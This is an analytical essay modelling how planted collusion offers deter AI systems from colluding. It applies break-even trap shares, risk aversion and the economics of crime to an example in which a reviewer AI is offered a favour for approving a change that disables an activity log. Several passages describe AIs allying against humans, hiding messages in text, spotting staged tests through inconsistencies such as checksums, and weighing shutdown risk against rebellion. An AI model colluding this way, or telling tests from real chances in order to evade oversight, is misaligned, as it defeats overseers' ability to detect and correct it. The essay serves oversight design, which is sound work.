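# Game-Theoretic Models of Collusion Offers When Some Offers Are Planted Traps

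## Planted collusion offers and the trust problem they create

Collusion is cooperation between parties who are supposed to keep each other in check, at the expense of whoever relies on those checks. Firms collude when they fix prices, and an auditor colludes when he signs accounts he knows to be false. A planted collusion offer is a staged invitation to collude. The people in charge of an AI system send it a message that seems to come from a willing accomplice, then see what it does. Police use the same method when they pose as criminals looking for a partner, and network defenders use a version of it when they set up decoy computers for intruders to attack.

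Staged offers can show which systems would collude. If systems come to expect staged offers, they will also find every real offer harder to believe, including those that overseers never see. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to calculate how much this doubt discourages collusion.

### A note in the code

Suppose one AI writes changes to a company's software and a second AI reviews each change before it goes live. In one of the files, the reviewer finds a note saying that the change will switch off part of the activity log that the company's staff read. The note adds that if the reviewer approves the change without comment, the writer will return the favor later.

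The reviewer can accept the offer by approving the change and keeping quiet, decline it by rejecting the change on ordinary grounds without mentioning the note, or report the note to the staff. It cannot tell whether the writing AI left the note as a sincere offer or the staff planted it.

In these models, a sender makes an offer and a receiver must answer it. The overseer controls the AIs, plants the traps and imposes the penalties. A genuine offer is one the sender intends to carry out, and a trap is one the overseer has staged.

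| The reviewer's choice | If the offer is genuine | If the offer is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The log goes dark and both AIs get what they hoped for, unless the scheme fails or somebody notices later | The overseer learns that the reviewer would collude, and penalises it |
| Decline | The deal falls through and the overseer hears nothing of it | The overseer learns that the reviewer refused but kept quiet |
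| Report | The overseer finds out about the writer | The overseer learns that the reviewer does its job |

If the recipient declines a genuine offer without reporting it, the overseer doesn't learn of the attempt and the sender can try someone else, so declining is less cautious than it looks.

Words like "gains" and "believes" are shorthand when applied to an AI here. The models require only that the AI's choices vary systematically with their likely consequences. Experiments are needed to determine whether the choices of actual AI agents do.

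### AIs that check other AIs

People cannot read everything that capable AI systems produce, and the obvious choice to help them is another AI. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* lists "AI checks and balances" among the ways things might go well. Some AIs would critique, supervise and even rewrite others, so the whole arrangement could be safe even if no single system in it was. The paper compares this to an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a company and gets the candidates to criticise one another.

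The plan depends on the critics not colluding. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written on AI risk, described this failure in a June 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He said many safety schemes rely on one AI behaving as its trainers intended and policing the rest. If all the AIs would like to take over and see a chance to act at the same time, none is left to stop the others.

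*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) presents two opposing views on whether AIs would restrain one another or act together. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The Foresight Institute, in its book *Gaming the Future*, expects a variety of AIs to reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI risk, replies that many equally strong AIs with different goals might cooperate so closely that they amount to one. Both views could be partly right, since AIs might hold each other to fair bargains and still act towards humans like a government that nobody can restrain.

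### Would AIs with different goals ally?

If training leaves two systems misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend, their goals will probably also differ from each other. The makers could try to exploit this difference by having each system inform on the other.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, is an extended case against this plan. It begins with some routes to an alliance that earlier writers had proposed:

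- Very capable reasoners may come to think alike, because for a given situation and a given goal there is a best way to work out what to do. Each AI could then predict the others by consulting itself, and all of them could settle on a joint plan without exchanging a word. Humans, who cannot predict the AIs in this way, would have no part in it.
- AIs that can read each other's code could agree to build a successor that pursues a weighted mix of all their goals, and could verify that it does. Humans could not verify it, so they could not join this treaty either.
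- AIs could hide messages in ordinary text, through odd phrasing or slightly strange programming habits. Overseers might pay an AI to expose such messages, but the first hidden message it reads may be a good argument for changing sides.

The post treats all of these as plausible but unnecessary. Its main argument is that strong parties can bargain with each other faster than weak parties can, so the resulting deal favors the strong. In one example, a tribe is caught between two industrial nations that hate each other, and a clever member of the tribe tries to set them against one another. But the two nations meet far more often than either meets the tribe, and they share a history the tribe does not know. His scheme leaks, the nation he meant to betray makes the other a better offer than his, and the two conspire against him.

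One commenter thought the post had argued against a weak position. He considered it more likely that AIs partly aligned with humans would form a coalition around human interests, while the rest would form an alliance of convenience, like the Axis powers in the Second World War, and fall out after winning. He also disputed the history, saying that colonial powers mostly fought each other while native peoples chose sides. Asked how often the colonised came out ahead, he said that outcomes varied a great deal and that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, probably in part because of the allies they chose. The exchange didn't settle the disagreement, because a few colonial episodes can support either account.

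Another commenter argued that well-built software services answer a short request and then forget it. An AI run this way does not know who sent the request or whether anyone is watching, and it has no memory with which to sustain a conspiracy. He did not claim that this was a complete safeguard, but he was tempted to predict that AI collusion would turn out to be science fiction. That prediction now looks wrong. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) collects simulations in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, and experiments in which language models passed secrets inside normal-looking text. The commenter's argument is still useful as design advice, but it does not describe agents that keep notes and work on one task for hours.

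*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case that designers can prevent such alliances, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates it with comments from 2025. Collusion is easy for a few similar actors who talk freely, watch each other's moves over many rounds, can succeed even if some drop out, and all know that these conditions hold. Drexler proposes using many dissimilar systems that have adversarial jobs, communicate through narrow channels, and make single decisions with no memory of earlier ones, so that any one critic can spoil the scheme. He adds that engineers have ordinary reasons to build this way, since varied critics improve the answers. The argument rests on design principles, not on a proof or a test, and the company in the example has few of these protections because it has only one writer and one reviewer, who are in regular contact.

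Loyalty probably matters little to whether two AIs collude. Suppose that each gets nothing it wants while humans stay in control, and has an even chance of getting everything it wants if they ally and win. Both then do better by allying, even if neither cares about the other's goals. The calculation changes if each AI counts the other's victory as a loss as large as the gain from its own, if one expects the other to betray it before they divide what they win, or if the offer may be planted and the ally may not exist.

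Planted offers exploit that last possibility. They are not on Drexler's list, but they act on its final item, shared knowledge of the situation: a receiver that cannot rule out a trap does not know that it has a partner at all. Even a sincere partner may be hard to read. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many misaligned AIs to be unsure what they would value on reflection, and hence less sure whether other AIs share their goals. (One reader objected that an AI could be unsure of its own values and still expect everybody's to converge.)

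### Telling an opportunity from a test

In his interview with Patel, Shulman described a problem close to the reviewer's, though he was discussing an AI waiting for a chance to seize power, not offers from other AIs. An AI that could always tell when it would get away with something could be honest only when observed and still pass every test. Real systems can't always tell, and overseers can exploit this by constructing situations in which a bit of dishonesty, or a move towards takeover, seems advantageous. Shulman thought that merely conditional loyalty would be hard to maintain under such testing.

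An AI with such plans would need to decide whether the moment to act had come or humans had staged an elaborate test. Shulman suggested that it might look for inconsistencies in the information it received, such as mismatched checksums (short codes computed from data to detect tampering). He added that if researchers can find how the AI represents "the checks have passed", they can trigger that representation artificially and see whether the forbidden behaviour follows.

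Overseers cannot test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over the world, because the AI might take it. Shulman suggested giving the AI the illusion of such a chance instead, or a smaller real one, such as a chance to seize control of its own reward signal. A collusion offer is probably easier to fake than a takeover opportunity, because it is only a message, and the company's staff can write the same message that a colluding AI would have written.

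Shulman mostly had training in mind. When an AI falls for a staged situation during training, the process adjusts it to make that behavior less likely. Game-theoretic models of traps usually take the receiver's aims as fixed and predict what it will choose. The same planted note could both train an AI and deter it, but we can't automatically infer from a result about deterrence how repeated traps affect an AI's aims.

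Traps also do nothing against some of the alliances described on LessWrong. If AIs can coordinate without messages because they reason alike, overseers have no message to imitate. If the reviewer can inspect the writer's code, it may be able to check whether the offer is sincere. Planted offers work where AIs have to approach each other through channels that the overseer can also write to, and the receiver can't check whether an offer is sincere.

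### Payoffs, beliefs and equilibrium

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party. The receiver's decision depends mainly on two payoffs, both measured against declining. The gain, V, is what the receiver expects from accepting a genuine offer, after allowing for the chance that the scheme fails or is discovered later. The penalty, L, is what it loses by accepting a trap. This might be a fine for a firm, while for AIs Idowu and colleagues list lower scores in training, the loss of tools or communication channels, and exclusion from further work.

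A party that receives a collusion offer cannot observe whether it is a trap. Its belief, the trap share q, is the probability it assigns to the offer being a trap. The trap share is a proportion of offers, not of all reviews, so if the reviewer checks ten thousand changes and finds two notes offering collusion, one of them planted, q is one half.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 100 offers are traps, and that an odd timestamp appears in 20 of the 50 traps and 5 of the 50 genuine offers. Of the 25 offers with an odd timestamp, 20 are traps, so a reviewer that sees one should estimate an 80% chance that the offer is a trap. Of the 75 offers without one, 30 are traps, so a normal timestamp lowers the estimate only slightly, from 50% to 40%.

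Expected value is the average payoff of a choice, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Let the gain and the penalty both be 10. After a clean timestamp, accepting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is better than the 0 from declining. After an odd timestamp, it has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. The trap share at which the reviewer should stop accepting is between 0.4 and 0.8, and a short formula gives the exact value.

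A best response is the choice with the highest expected value, given what the other parties are doing. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which everybody is making a best response to everybody else, so nobody gains by changing course alone. Finding one can be difficult because each side's best response depends on what the other does. If the company never plants notes, the reviewer's best response to a tempting note is to accept it. If the reviewer accepts, the company does better by planting some. If the company plants so many that the reviewer always refuses, the traps no longer catch anything, and the staff will be inclined to stop spending time on them, which brings back the first situation. Whether the staff can commit to continuing anyway matters a good deal.

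### Models made for people and firms

There seems to be no published model of an AI weighing a collusion offer that its overseers may have staged, but related research covers parts of the problem. Economists of crime treat an offender as someone who weighs the proceeds against the chance and size of punishment, and the receiver of a collusion offer faces nearly the same choice. The literature on adverse selection concerns markets where buyers cannot tell good products from bad, and where their doubt can drive the good products out. Genuine collusion offers correspond to the good products. Economists who study collusion in organisations ask how an employer should write contracts when a supervisor and a subordinate can make a side deal. Computer security researchers have modelled honeypots, the decoy machines mentioned earlier, including how many of them a defender should run.

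All of this work assumes that the players are people, or firms run by people, and AIs differ from them in ways that affect the models' basic quantities. Idowu and colleagues point out that investigators can trace a cartel's decision to particular individuals, while nobody can easily say which part of an AI's training produced a collusive result, or whether the AI meant to coordinate. They also raise the problem of identity, since a developer can respond to a sanction on one model by releasing a slightly altered copy with a clean record. Harmful collusion may also be hard to tell from useful cooperation, and a reviewer that has learned to distrust every friendly message from the writer will review less well.

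The identity problem affects what L means. A fine deters a firm because the firm will still exist when the fine is due and prefers not to pay it. An overseer can announce that colluding models will be retrained or deleted, but L measures how much that punishment matters to the AI when it chooses. If the AI's aims do not include its own survival, L could be close to zero.

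## Deciding on one offer: trap share, gain and penalty

Whether the reviewer does better by accepting the note's offer depends on the trap share q, the gain V and the penalty L.

### The acceptance rule

Declining counts as zero. Accepting brings V with probability 1 − q and costs L with probability q, so on average it is worth (1 − q)V − qL. A risk-neutral reviewer, meaning one that cares only about the average, therefore accepts if

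(1 − q)V > qL.

To find the point where the reviewer is indifferent, set the two sides equal. Multiplying out gives V − qV = qL, so V = q(V + L), and the break-even trap share is

q* = V/(V + L).

The reviewer does better by accepting below that share and by declining above it. In the timestamp example, the gain and the penalty were both 10, so the break-even share was 50%. Accepting was therefore the better choice at a trap share of 40% but not at 80%.

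Only the size of the penalty relative to the gain matters, so nobody has to put either in dollars.

| Penalty as a multiple of the gain (L/V) | Break-even trap share (q*) | Traps per 100 genuine offers at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90% | 900 |
| 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 9 | 10% | about 11 |
| 99 | 1% | about 1 |

The last column is the trap ratio r, multiplied by 100. Dividing both sides of the acceptance rule by (1 − q) gives V > rL, which is often easier to use. Because q is the receiver's belief, a reviewer that thinks one offer in five is a trap will decide using q = 0.2, even if the true share is one in a hundred.

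### The same rule in the economics of crime

Economists have used this kind of calculation for decades. In *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 essay, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offense if its expected utility, or payoff, exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives. Becker added that the approach does not require perfect knowledge or very fast calculation.

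In Becker's formula, the offender receives an income from the crime and, with some probability, is also punished. If he is risk-neutral and his alternative is worth nothing, he offends when the income exceeds the probability of conviction times the punishment. Becker's thief has the loot even if the police catch him, unless the court takes it back. A reviewer that accepts a planted note has no accomplice, so it misses out on the gain it expected and also receives the penalty. Setting the punishment in Becker's formula to V + L therefore gives the condition V > q(V + L), which is the same as the acceptance rule.

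Miceli (2005), in *Criminal Solicitation, Entrapment, and the Enforcement of Law*, added police decoys to the economic model of crime. In one of his examples, a man who wants to buy drugs picks at random from n places where dealers are known to hang out. On a given night, x of these places have a real dealer. The police create y more places, each with an officer posing as a dealer, so the man now chooses from n + y places.

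- With probability (n − x)/(n + y) he finds nobody, and neither gains nor loses.
- With probability x/(n + y) he finds a real dealer and gets something worth g to him. The police may still catch him later, with probability p, and impose a sanction s, so this outcome is worth g − ps on average.
- With probability y/(n + y) he meets an officer, gets nothing and pays s for certain.

His expected return from going out is the sum of these:

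[x/(n + y)](g − ps) − [y/(n + y)]s.

He goes if this isn't negative. Multiplying by (n + y)/x removes n, because places where he finds nobody cost him nothing, and leaves

g ≥ (p + y/x)s.

Moving ps to the left side gives g − ps ≥ (y/x)s, which is the acceptance rule in different notation. The left side is V, the gain from a genuine opportunity after allowing for later detection. On the right, y/x is the number of decoys per real dealer, or the trap ratio r, and s is the penalty L.

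Suppose the drugs are worth 20 to the buyer, the sanction is 100, and the police later catch 5% of people who buy from real dealers. Later detection costs him 5 on average, so V is 15. Decoys begin to deter him when there are 15 of them for every 100 real dealers, so that 13% of opportunities (15 of 115) are traps. To get the same deterrence without decoys, the police would have to raise the detection rate from 5% to 20%. The two effects add in Miceli's formula, so one more decoy per 100 real dealers deters as much as one more percentage point of detection.

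Buyers differ in how much they want the drugs, so Miceli draws g from a distribution. In the illustration, everyone whose gain is above 5 looks for drugs when there are no decoys, but only those with gains above 20 do when there are 15 decoys per 100. The number of buyers falls gradually as the police add decoys, even though each buyer follows a strict cutoff.

Miceli assumes that search is free, that a sting brings no gain, and that the sanction is the same for a sting as for a real purchase. An overseer might break the last assumption, for instance by retraining an AI that accepts a trap but deleting one that really colluded. The acceptance rule still works if V includes the expected loss from deletion and L the loss from retraining. More importantly, Miceli's buyer goes looking for a dealer, so decoys can only discourage people who would otherwise have gone looking, whereas a note in the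 code reaches a reviewer that was not looking for a partner.

He also considers police who sometimes arrest people who stayed away. If such a person's chance of arrest is a fraction θ of an active buyer's chance of meeting a decoy, the threshold falls to g ≥ [p + (y/x)(1 − θ)]s, because staying away no longer rules out arrest. With θ at one half, the police in the illustration need 30 decoys per 100 dealers instead of 15. An overseer would make the same mistake by penalising a reviewer that turned down a trap, because any penalty for declining is subtracted from L.

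### More traps or larger penalties

For a risk-neutral receiver, doubling the trap ratio deters as much as doubling the penalty, because the condition V > rL depends only on the product of the two. This equivalence does not hold for the trap share, since going from 100 traps per 100 genuine offers to 200 doubles the ratio but raises the share only from 50% to 67%.

Raising the trap share and raising the penalty can cost the overseer very different amounts. Becker pointed out that a higher chance of conviction requires more police and courts, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing. If offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them very heavily. For traps, this would mean planting hardly any and attaching an enormous penalty to each.

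Attitudes to risk change the comparison. A risk-averse agent values a gamble at less than its average payoff, and a risk-seeking agent values it at more. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill propose that developers train AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. They recommend a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion, which gives an amount x the value 1 − e^(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion to risk. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with α at 0.01 per dollar. A coin flip for $100 or nothing pays $50 on average, but this agent values it at about $38.

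If such an agent receives a collusion offer with a gain of $100 and a penalty of $100, the gain has a utility of 0.63 and the loss has a utility of −1.72. The agent therefore breaks even at 0.63/1.72, or about 37 traps per 100 genuine offers. Doubling the penalty lowers the utility of the loss to −6.39 and the break-even point to about 10 traps per 100 genuine offers. The table compares this agent with a risk-neutral one and with a risk-seeking one whose utility function curves the other way by the same amount (e^(0.01x) − 1). All figures are illustrative.

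| Attitude to risk | Traps per 100 genuine offers at break-even, penalty $100 | The same, penalty $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 37 (trap share 27%) | 10 (9%) |
| Risk-neutral | 100 (50%) | 50 (33%) |
| Risk-seeking | 272 (73%) | 199 (67%) |

Doubling the penalty cuts the number of traps needed by half for the risk-neutral agent, by almost three quarters for the risk-averse one, and by only about a quarter for the risk-seeking one. Becker proved the general version for crime, which is that a given percentage increase in punishment deters a risk-averse person more than the same percentage increase in the probability of conviction, and the reverse is true of a risk-seeking person. An overseer facing a risk-seeking AI should therefore add traps rather than increase the penalty.

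The recommended function also levels off, and beyond a few hundred dollars extra money adds almost nothing. For the risk-averse agent in the table, even an unlimited gain would not justify risking a $100 penalty once the trap share passed 37%. Thornley and MacAskill apply this property to cases where outsiders, or other misaligned AIs, try to hire an AI away from its developer. The AI may suspect that the offer is a test or that the other party won't pay. A bigger offer can't make up for this doubt, because the AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe.

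Training can produce some of this aversion. Dhoot and colleagues wrote short character descriptions with lines such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", and trained four open models to behave as if the description were always in their prompt. On the standard test questions, the two Gemma models became about as risk-averse as they were with the description in the prompt, while the two Qwen models changed much less. The larger Gemma model became too risk-averse and turned down bets near the borderline that it should have taken. All four models also became more inclined to choose earlier rewards. This could weaken deterrence, because penalties such as retraining or the loss of future work come after the deal, and an AI that discounts the future more heavily will have a smaller L.

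Suppose the receiver doesn't know how active its overseers are and, instead of having a definite estimate of q, thinks the trap share is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. An agent that maximises expected value acts as though the share were 30%. People often react differently when they don't know the odds. In *Ambiguity aversion and the criminal process*, Segal and Stein say that an ambiguity-averse person gives extra weight to the unfavorable outcome, as criminal defendants typically do when they face a jury. An AI that did this might treat the 30% as 40%, and with a break-even share of 35% it would decline an offer it would otherwise accept. Segal and Stein add that prosecutors do not share the defendant's aversion, because they bring many cases and care about the overall conviction rate. An overseer that runs many traps is in the same position.

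### Why penalties have a ceiling

Becker's policy of saving money on enforcement by making punishments rare but very large requires the offender to have a great deal to lose. In Miceli's model, the largest possible fine is the offender's entire wealth. An overseer faces the same limit because it can only take away what the AI would otherwise have had, so deletion is the maximum penalty unless the overseer is willing to inflict something worse.

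To show the limit, replace the gain and the penalty with the value of each outcome to the AI. Let G be the value of successful collusion, W the value of declining and carrying on as before, and C the value of being caught in a trap. Then V is G − W and L is W − C. Their sum is G − C, so

q* = (G − W)/(G − C).

Suppose successful collusion is worth 100 and being caught is worth 0. If carrying on as before is worth 90, the break-even share is (100 − 90)/100, or 10%. If carrying on is worth only 20, the break-even share is 80%. The overseer's punishment leaves the AI with nothing in both cases, but the AI has less to lose in the second.

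Each unit an overseer adds to W therefore lowers the gain from colluding by one and raises the penalty by one. The overseer can raise W by making continued honest work more valuable to the AI or, if it rewards reports, by making reporting more attractive than staying silent.

An AI's prospects under human control may be poor because developers replace their models often. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives a formula for how this affects W. If an AI earns one unit of reward per step and values each later step 1% less than the one before, its future is worth 100 units if nobody ever shuts it down, but only about 50 if there is a 1% chance of shutdown at every step. The table below gives W and q* for other chances of shutdown, assuming that collusion would end the risk of shutdown (G = 100) and that being caught means immediate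 deletion (C = 0).

| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of carrying on (W) | Break-even trap share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 9% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 5% | 17 | 83% |

Saklakov modelled an AI that seizes power alone and knows it will succeed. His conclusion that a far-sighted misaligned AI would fight by default depends heavily on that certainty of success. The arithmetic for W doesn't depend on it, though, and implies that regularly retiring models weakens a developer's threat to delete them.

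Thornley and MacAskill start from the same problem, that an AI that wants to make paperclips and can expect its developers to modify it as soon as it starts making them has little to lose by rebelling. They propose paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money, subject to vetting, on whatever they value. In *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny and colleagues recommend similar deals with AIs that conspire against their developers but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. Such AIs may not have other good options, so a modest offer could be their best one.

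Paying a risk-neutral AI to decline works badly if the collusion offer is for something vast. If the offer is a share in a takeover that would be worth the whole universe, the overseer would have to offer 90% of the universe for declining to bring the break-even trap share down to 10%. With the risk-averse utility function described above, a payment of $394 that the AI is sure to receive is worth 98 on a scale where nothing is 0 and the universe is 100, so the break-even share is only 2%. If the AI thinks there is just a 51% chance that the humans will pay, W falls to 50 and the break-even share rises to 50%. The AI's trust in the payment therefore matters far more here than the payment's size.

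Traps may damage that trust. Thornley and MacAskill expect developers and users to make fake offers of payment to AIs, and warn that AIs will then doubt the real ones. They suggest, among other things, setting aside channels on which nobody ever makes a fake offer. An overseer that uses both payments and traps has a particular reason to do this, because the staff who promise to pay the reviewer might also have planted the note. It could plant messages in places like the code but never in the channel where it makes promises.

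The decision also depends on which AI receives the payment or penalty. A developer can run many copies of one model, and Thornley and MacAskill leave open whether a copy would care about what the others receive. If it doesn't care, and it stops running when the review ends, the overseer has nothing to take from it, so W equals C and L is zero. The copy then gains by accepting any offer that has some chance of being genuine and worth having. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying each running copy separately, which would cost about 10 cents a day for an AI with the risk aversion described above.

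### Whether AIs maximise expected value

The acceptance rule describes an ideal decision-maker, but a language model may not weigh probabilities against payoffs consistently. Thornley and MacAskill concede that computing the best choice is generally intractable, so an AI can at most approximate it. Their proposal requires only that the AI tend to prefer likely modest rewards to unlikely large ones. Deterrence by traps similarly requires that an AI become less willing to accept offers as the trap share or the penalty rises.

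*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose between gambles. In the basic task, a model could take a 50% chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, or a sure amount between 5 and 15. The researchers repeated each choice 50 times to find the sure amount at which the model switched. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens, which is clearly risk-averse. GPT-5.1 switched at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral because the sure amounts went up in whole tokens.

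The researchers think newer models increasingly solve the problem by calculating the expected value. Earlier models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the options together or could reason before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. The answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 also hardly changed when the researchers reworded the question or reordered the options, but those of Claude Opus 5 moved by as much as 1.5 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues call Opus 5 the more stable model, but their own figures show the opposite. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was extremely risk-averse and often refused to choose.

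This makes the objection weaker than it would have been a few years ago, at least for some models and simple bets. GPT-5.6 Sol treated many scenarios as plain arithmetic, as the receiver in the acceptance rule does, even when they involved legal or moral constraints. But it became more cautious as the stakes grew. When the average payoff of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, it went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8% of that payoff for certainty. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from giving up about 5% to 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. If this pattern carried over to collusion, a break-even trap share measured with small offers would be too high for large ones, and overseers would need fewer traps than they expected.

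The researchers also told the models that their tokens would determine rewards such as extra computing power or how strongly someone would steer their later answers towards helpfulness. Of the 20 changes in behaviour that were statistically reliable, 18 were towards the safe option. This is weak evidence that AIs care about the kinds of things an overseer could take away, because nobody delivered the rewards and the models may have been copying the way people write about real stakes.

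Some scenarios produced no trade-off. When a bad result triggered a drastic consequence, such as closing a bridge or seizing a bank, some models seemed to treat the limit as absolute and kept to it however the researchers phrased the question. An AI with a similar rule against collusion would decline every offer, however many were traps. Traps would catch but not deter an AI that always kept its promises to other AIs, because it would accept every offer. The acceptance rule is useful only for predicting the behavior of AIs between these extremes.

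All the gambles had even odds, while many of the trap shares in this section are closer to 10% or 1%. People tend to misjudge small probabilities, and Mikaelson and colleagues did not test whether models do the same. They also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model acts as an agent, when it must notice that an offer might be a trap and estimate q itself.

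## When a small number of traps is enough

Traps can be rare in an AI's work and still make up most of the collusion offers it receives. Suppose the reviewer gets a genuine offer in 1 of every 10,000 code changes, and the staff plant a trap in 1 of every 1,000. Over 10,000 changes, it will see about ten traps and one genuine offer, so about 91% of the offers are traps.

"Trap rate" can mean traps per interaction or traps per offer. The first measures how much planting the overseer has to do. The second, the trap share q, affects whether the reviewer gains by accepting. If traps arrive at a rate t per interaction and genuine offers at a rate g, the trap ratio r is t/g, and the acceptance rule V > rL becomes V > (t/g)L. The table shows how much deterrence the overseer gets from planting a trap in 1 of every 1,000 interactions.

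| Genuine offers | Trap share | Accepting pays if the gain exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 interactions | 9% | a tenth of the penalty |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | the penalty |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 10 times the penalty |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 100 times the penalty |

The overseer chooses t but can only guess at g, because it learns of few genuine offers that reviewers don't report. The reviewer must also guess g. If it wrongly thinks that genuine offers are common, it will accept a trap, and the overseer will catch the reviewer without having deterred it.

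### Scammers with few victims

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, did this calculation for email fraud. The scammer is in the reviewer's position, because he has to decide whom to pursue without knowing who will pay. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each person who answers takes hours of correspondence. Herley supposes that a fraction d of people are viable victims, each worth a net gain G, and that the scammer loses his effort, C, on everybody else. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

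d > C/(G + C).

This is the acceptance rule with d in place of 1 − q, G in place of V and C in place of L. If only 1% of people are viable, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost.

A scammer can do better by ranking people and pursuing the most promising. In Herley's main example, the gain is nine times the cost, and the ranking puts a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time. When 10% of people are viable, the scammer makes the most money by pursuing 82% of the viable people and 18% of the rest. When only 1% are viable, he should pursue 34% of the viable people and 1.3% of the rest. The share of the population he robs falls from 8.2% to 0.34%, a factor of 24, although viable people are only ten times rarer.

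Herley suggests that defenders exploit this by adding fake victims, as hobbyists called scam-baiters do when they waste a scammer's time. He expects a dramatic effect, but his figures overstate it. Adding nine decoys for every existing person lowers the viable fraction from 10% to 1% without removing any real victims. The scammer then robs 34% of them instead of 82%, so the number of victims falls by a factor of 2.4. Herley's figures give a 24-fold drop because they count the decoys as part of the population. The same correction reduces the largest drop he cites for decoys from 3,500-fold to 350-fold, which is still large and occurs where viable victims are already extremely rare.

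The scammer only wastes effort when he makes a mistake, since Herley assumes that internet criminals run a negligible risk of arrest. If an AI accepts a trap, its developer may retrain or delete it, which also makes it harder for the AI to learn from experience. Herley argues that even the scammer has trouble learning what real victims look like, because he needs many examples and can't find enough when victims are rare. But the scammer can move on to the next person after a mistake. If the developer retrains an AI after its first mistake, the AI would have to learn about traps some other way, such as by reading about them.

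Herley's paper is a derivation supported by little data. He found that 51% of the scam emails on one website mentioned Nigeria, and argued that scammers choose such a notorious story to put off everyone except the most gullible. *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a reply from Cognition and Culture, objects that he had no data on which emails succeeded, and that the Nigerian ones may come from beginners who mostly fail.

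### Plans that need many acceptances

Some schemes succeed only if the AI accepts many offers. For example, the reviewer might have to approve 100 changes, each requested by a different sender, for a large data theft to go unnoticed. If each offer is independently a trap with probability q, the chance that none of n offers is a trap is (1 − q)^n. With 100 offers, that chance is 37% if 1% of offers are traps and 0.6% if 5% are.

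Suppose the gain V comes only at the end, and the first trap costs L and stops the plan. Starting is worthwhile if

(1 − q)^n V > [1 − (1 − q)^n] L,

which gives a break-even trap share of

1 − [L/(V + L)]^(1/n).

With n = 1 this is the V/(V + L) of the single offer. The table gives the break-even share for longer plans.

| Acceptances needed | Gain equal to the penalty | Gain 9 times the penalty | Gain 99 times the penalty |
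|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 21% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.46% |

When the gain equals the penalty, it takes about 7 traps per 1,000 genuine offers to deter a plan that needs 100 acceptances, compared with 1,000 traps for a plan that needs only one. Increasing the gain also does less to keep a long plan worthwhile than a short one. For a plan that needs 100 acceptances, making the gain 99 times as large raises the share of traps at which the plan breaks even from 0.7% to only 4.5%.

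These figures apply to an AI that is deciding whether to begin. If it has already accepted 99 offers safely and needs only one more, the break-even trap share for the last offer is 50% again. A low trap share won't deter it then, although few AIs would get that far.

The formula also assumes that the offers are independent, which may be wrong if they come from one partner. Once the writing AI has returned a favor that the staff would never have allowed, the reviewer has good reason to trust its later notes. Most of the risk is then in the first exchange, and the chance of avoiding a trap over 100 exchanges could be closer to 1 − q than to (1 − q)^100. The staff can restore some doubt by forging later notes in the writing AI's name. If each acceptance benefits the reviewer immediately, it can apply the single-offer rule each time.

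Traps may also change which plans an AI prefers. CNA (2024), a US research organisation, describes a model of cyber combat in which the cumulative chance of detection kept growing even for highly skilled intruders. An intruder might therefore do better to achieve what it can quickly and leave. An AI that expects traps has a similar reason to look for a scheme that needs two acceptances instead of 100, even if that scheme achieves less.

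### Conspiracies with many members

A conspiracy of many AIs faces the same compounding risk, because any one of them may give it away. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled this for people. If each of N members has a probability p of leaking the secret in a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes uses this as the yearly rate at which the conspiracy fails. That caps the rate at one failure a year, which makes very large conspiracies look safer than they should but has little effect on those with a few thousand members.

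He estimated p from three exposed scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. His lowest estimate, about four leaks per million members per year, came from PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance program, for which he counted up to 30,000 people over six years. At that rate, a conspiracy can have only about 2,500 members if its risk of exposure is to stay below 5% over five years, and about 1,250 over ten. His highest estimate, from a scandal over the FBI's forensic laboratory, is 60 times larger and would reduce the five-year limit to about 42 people.

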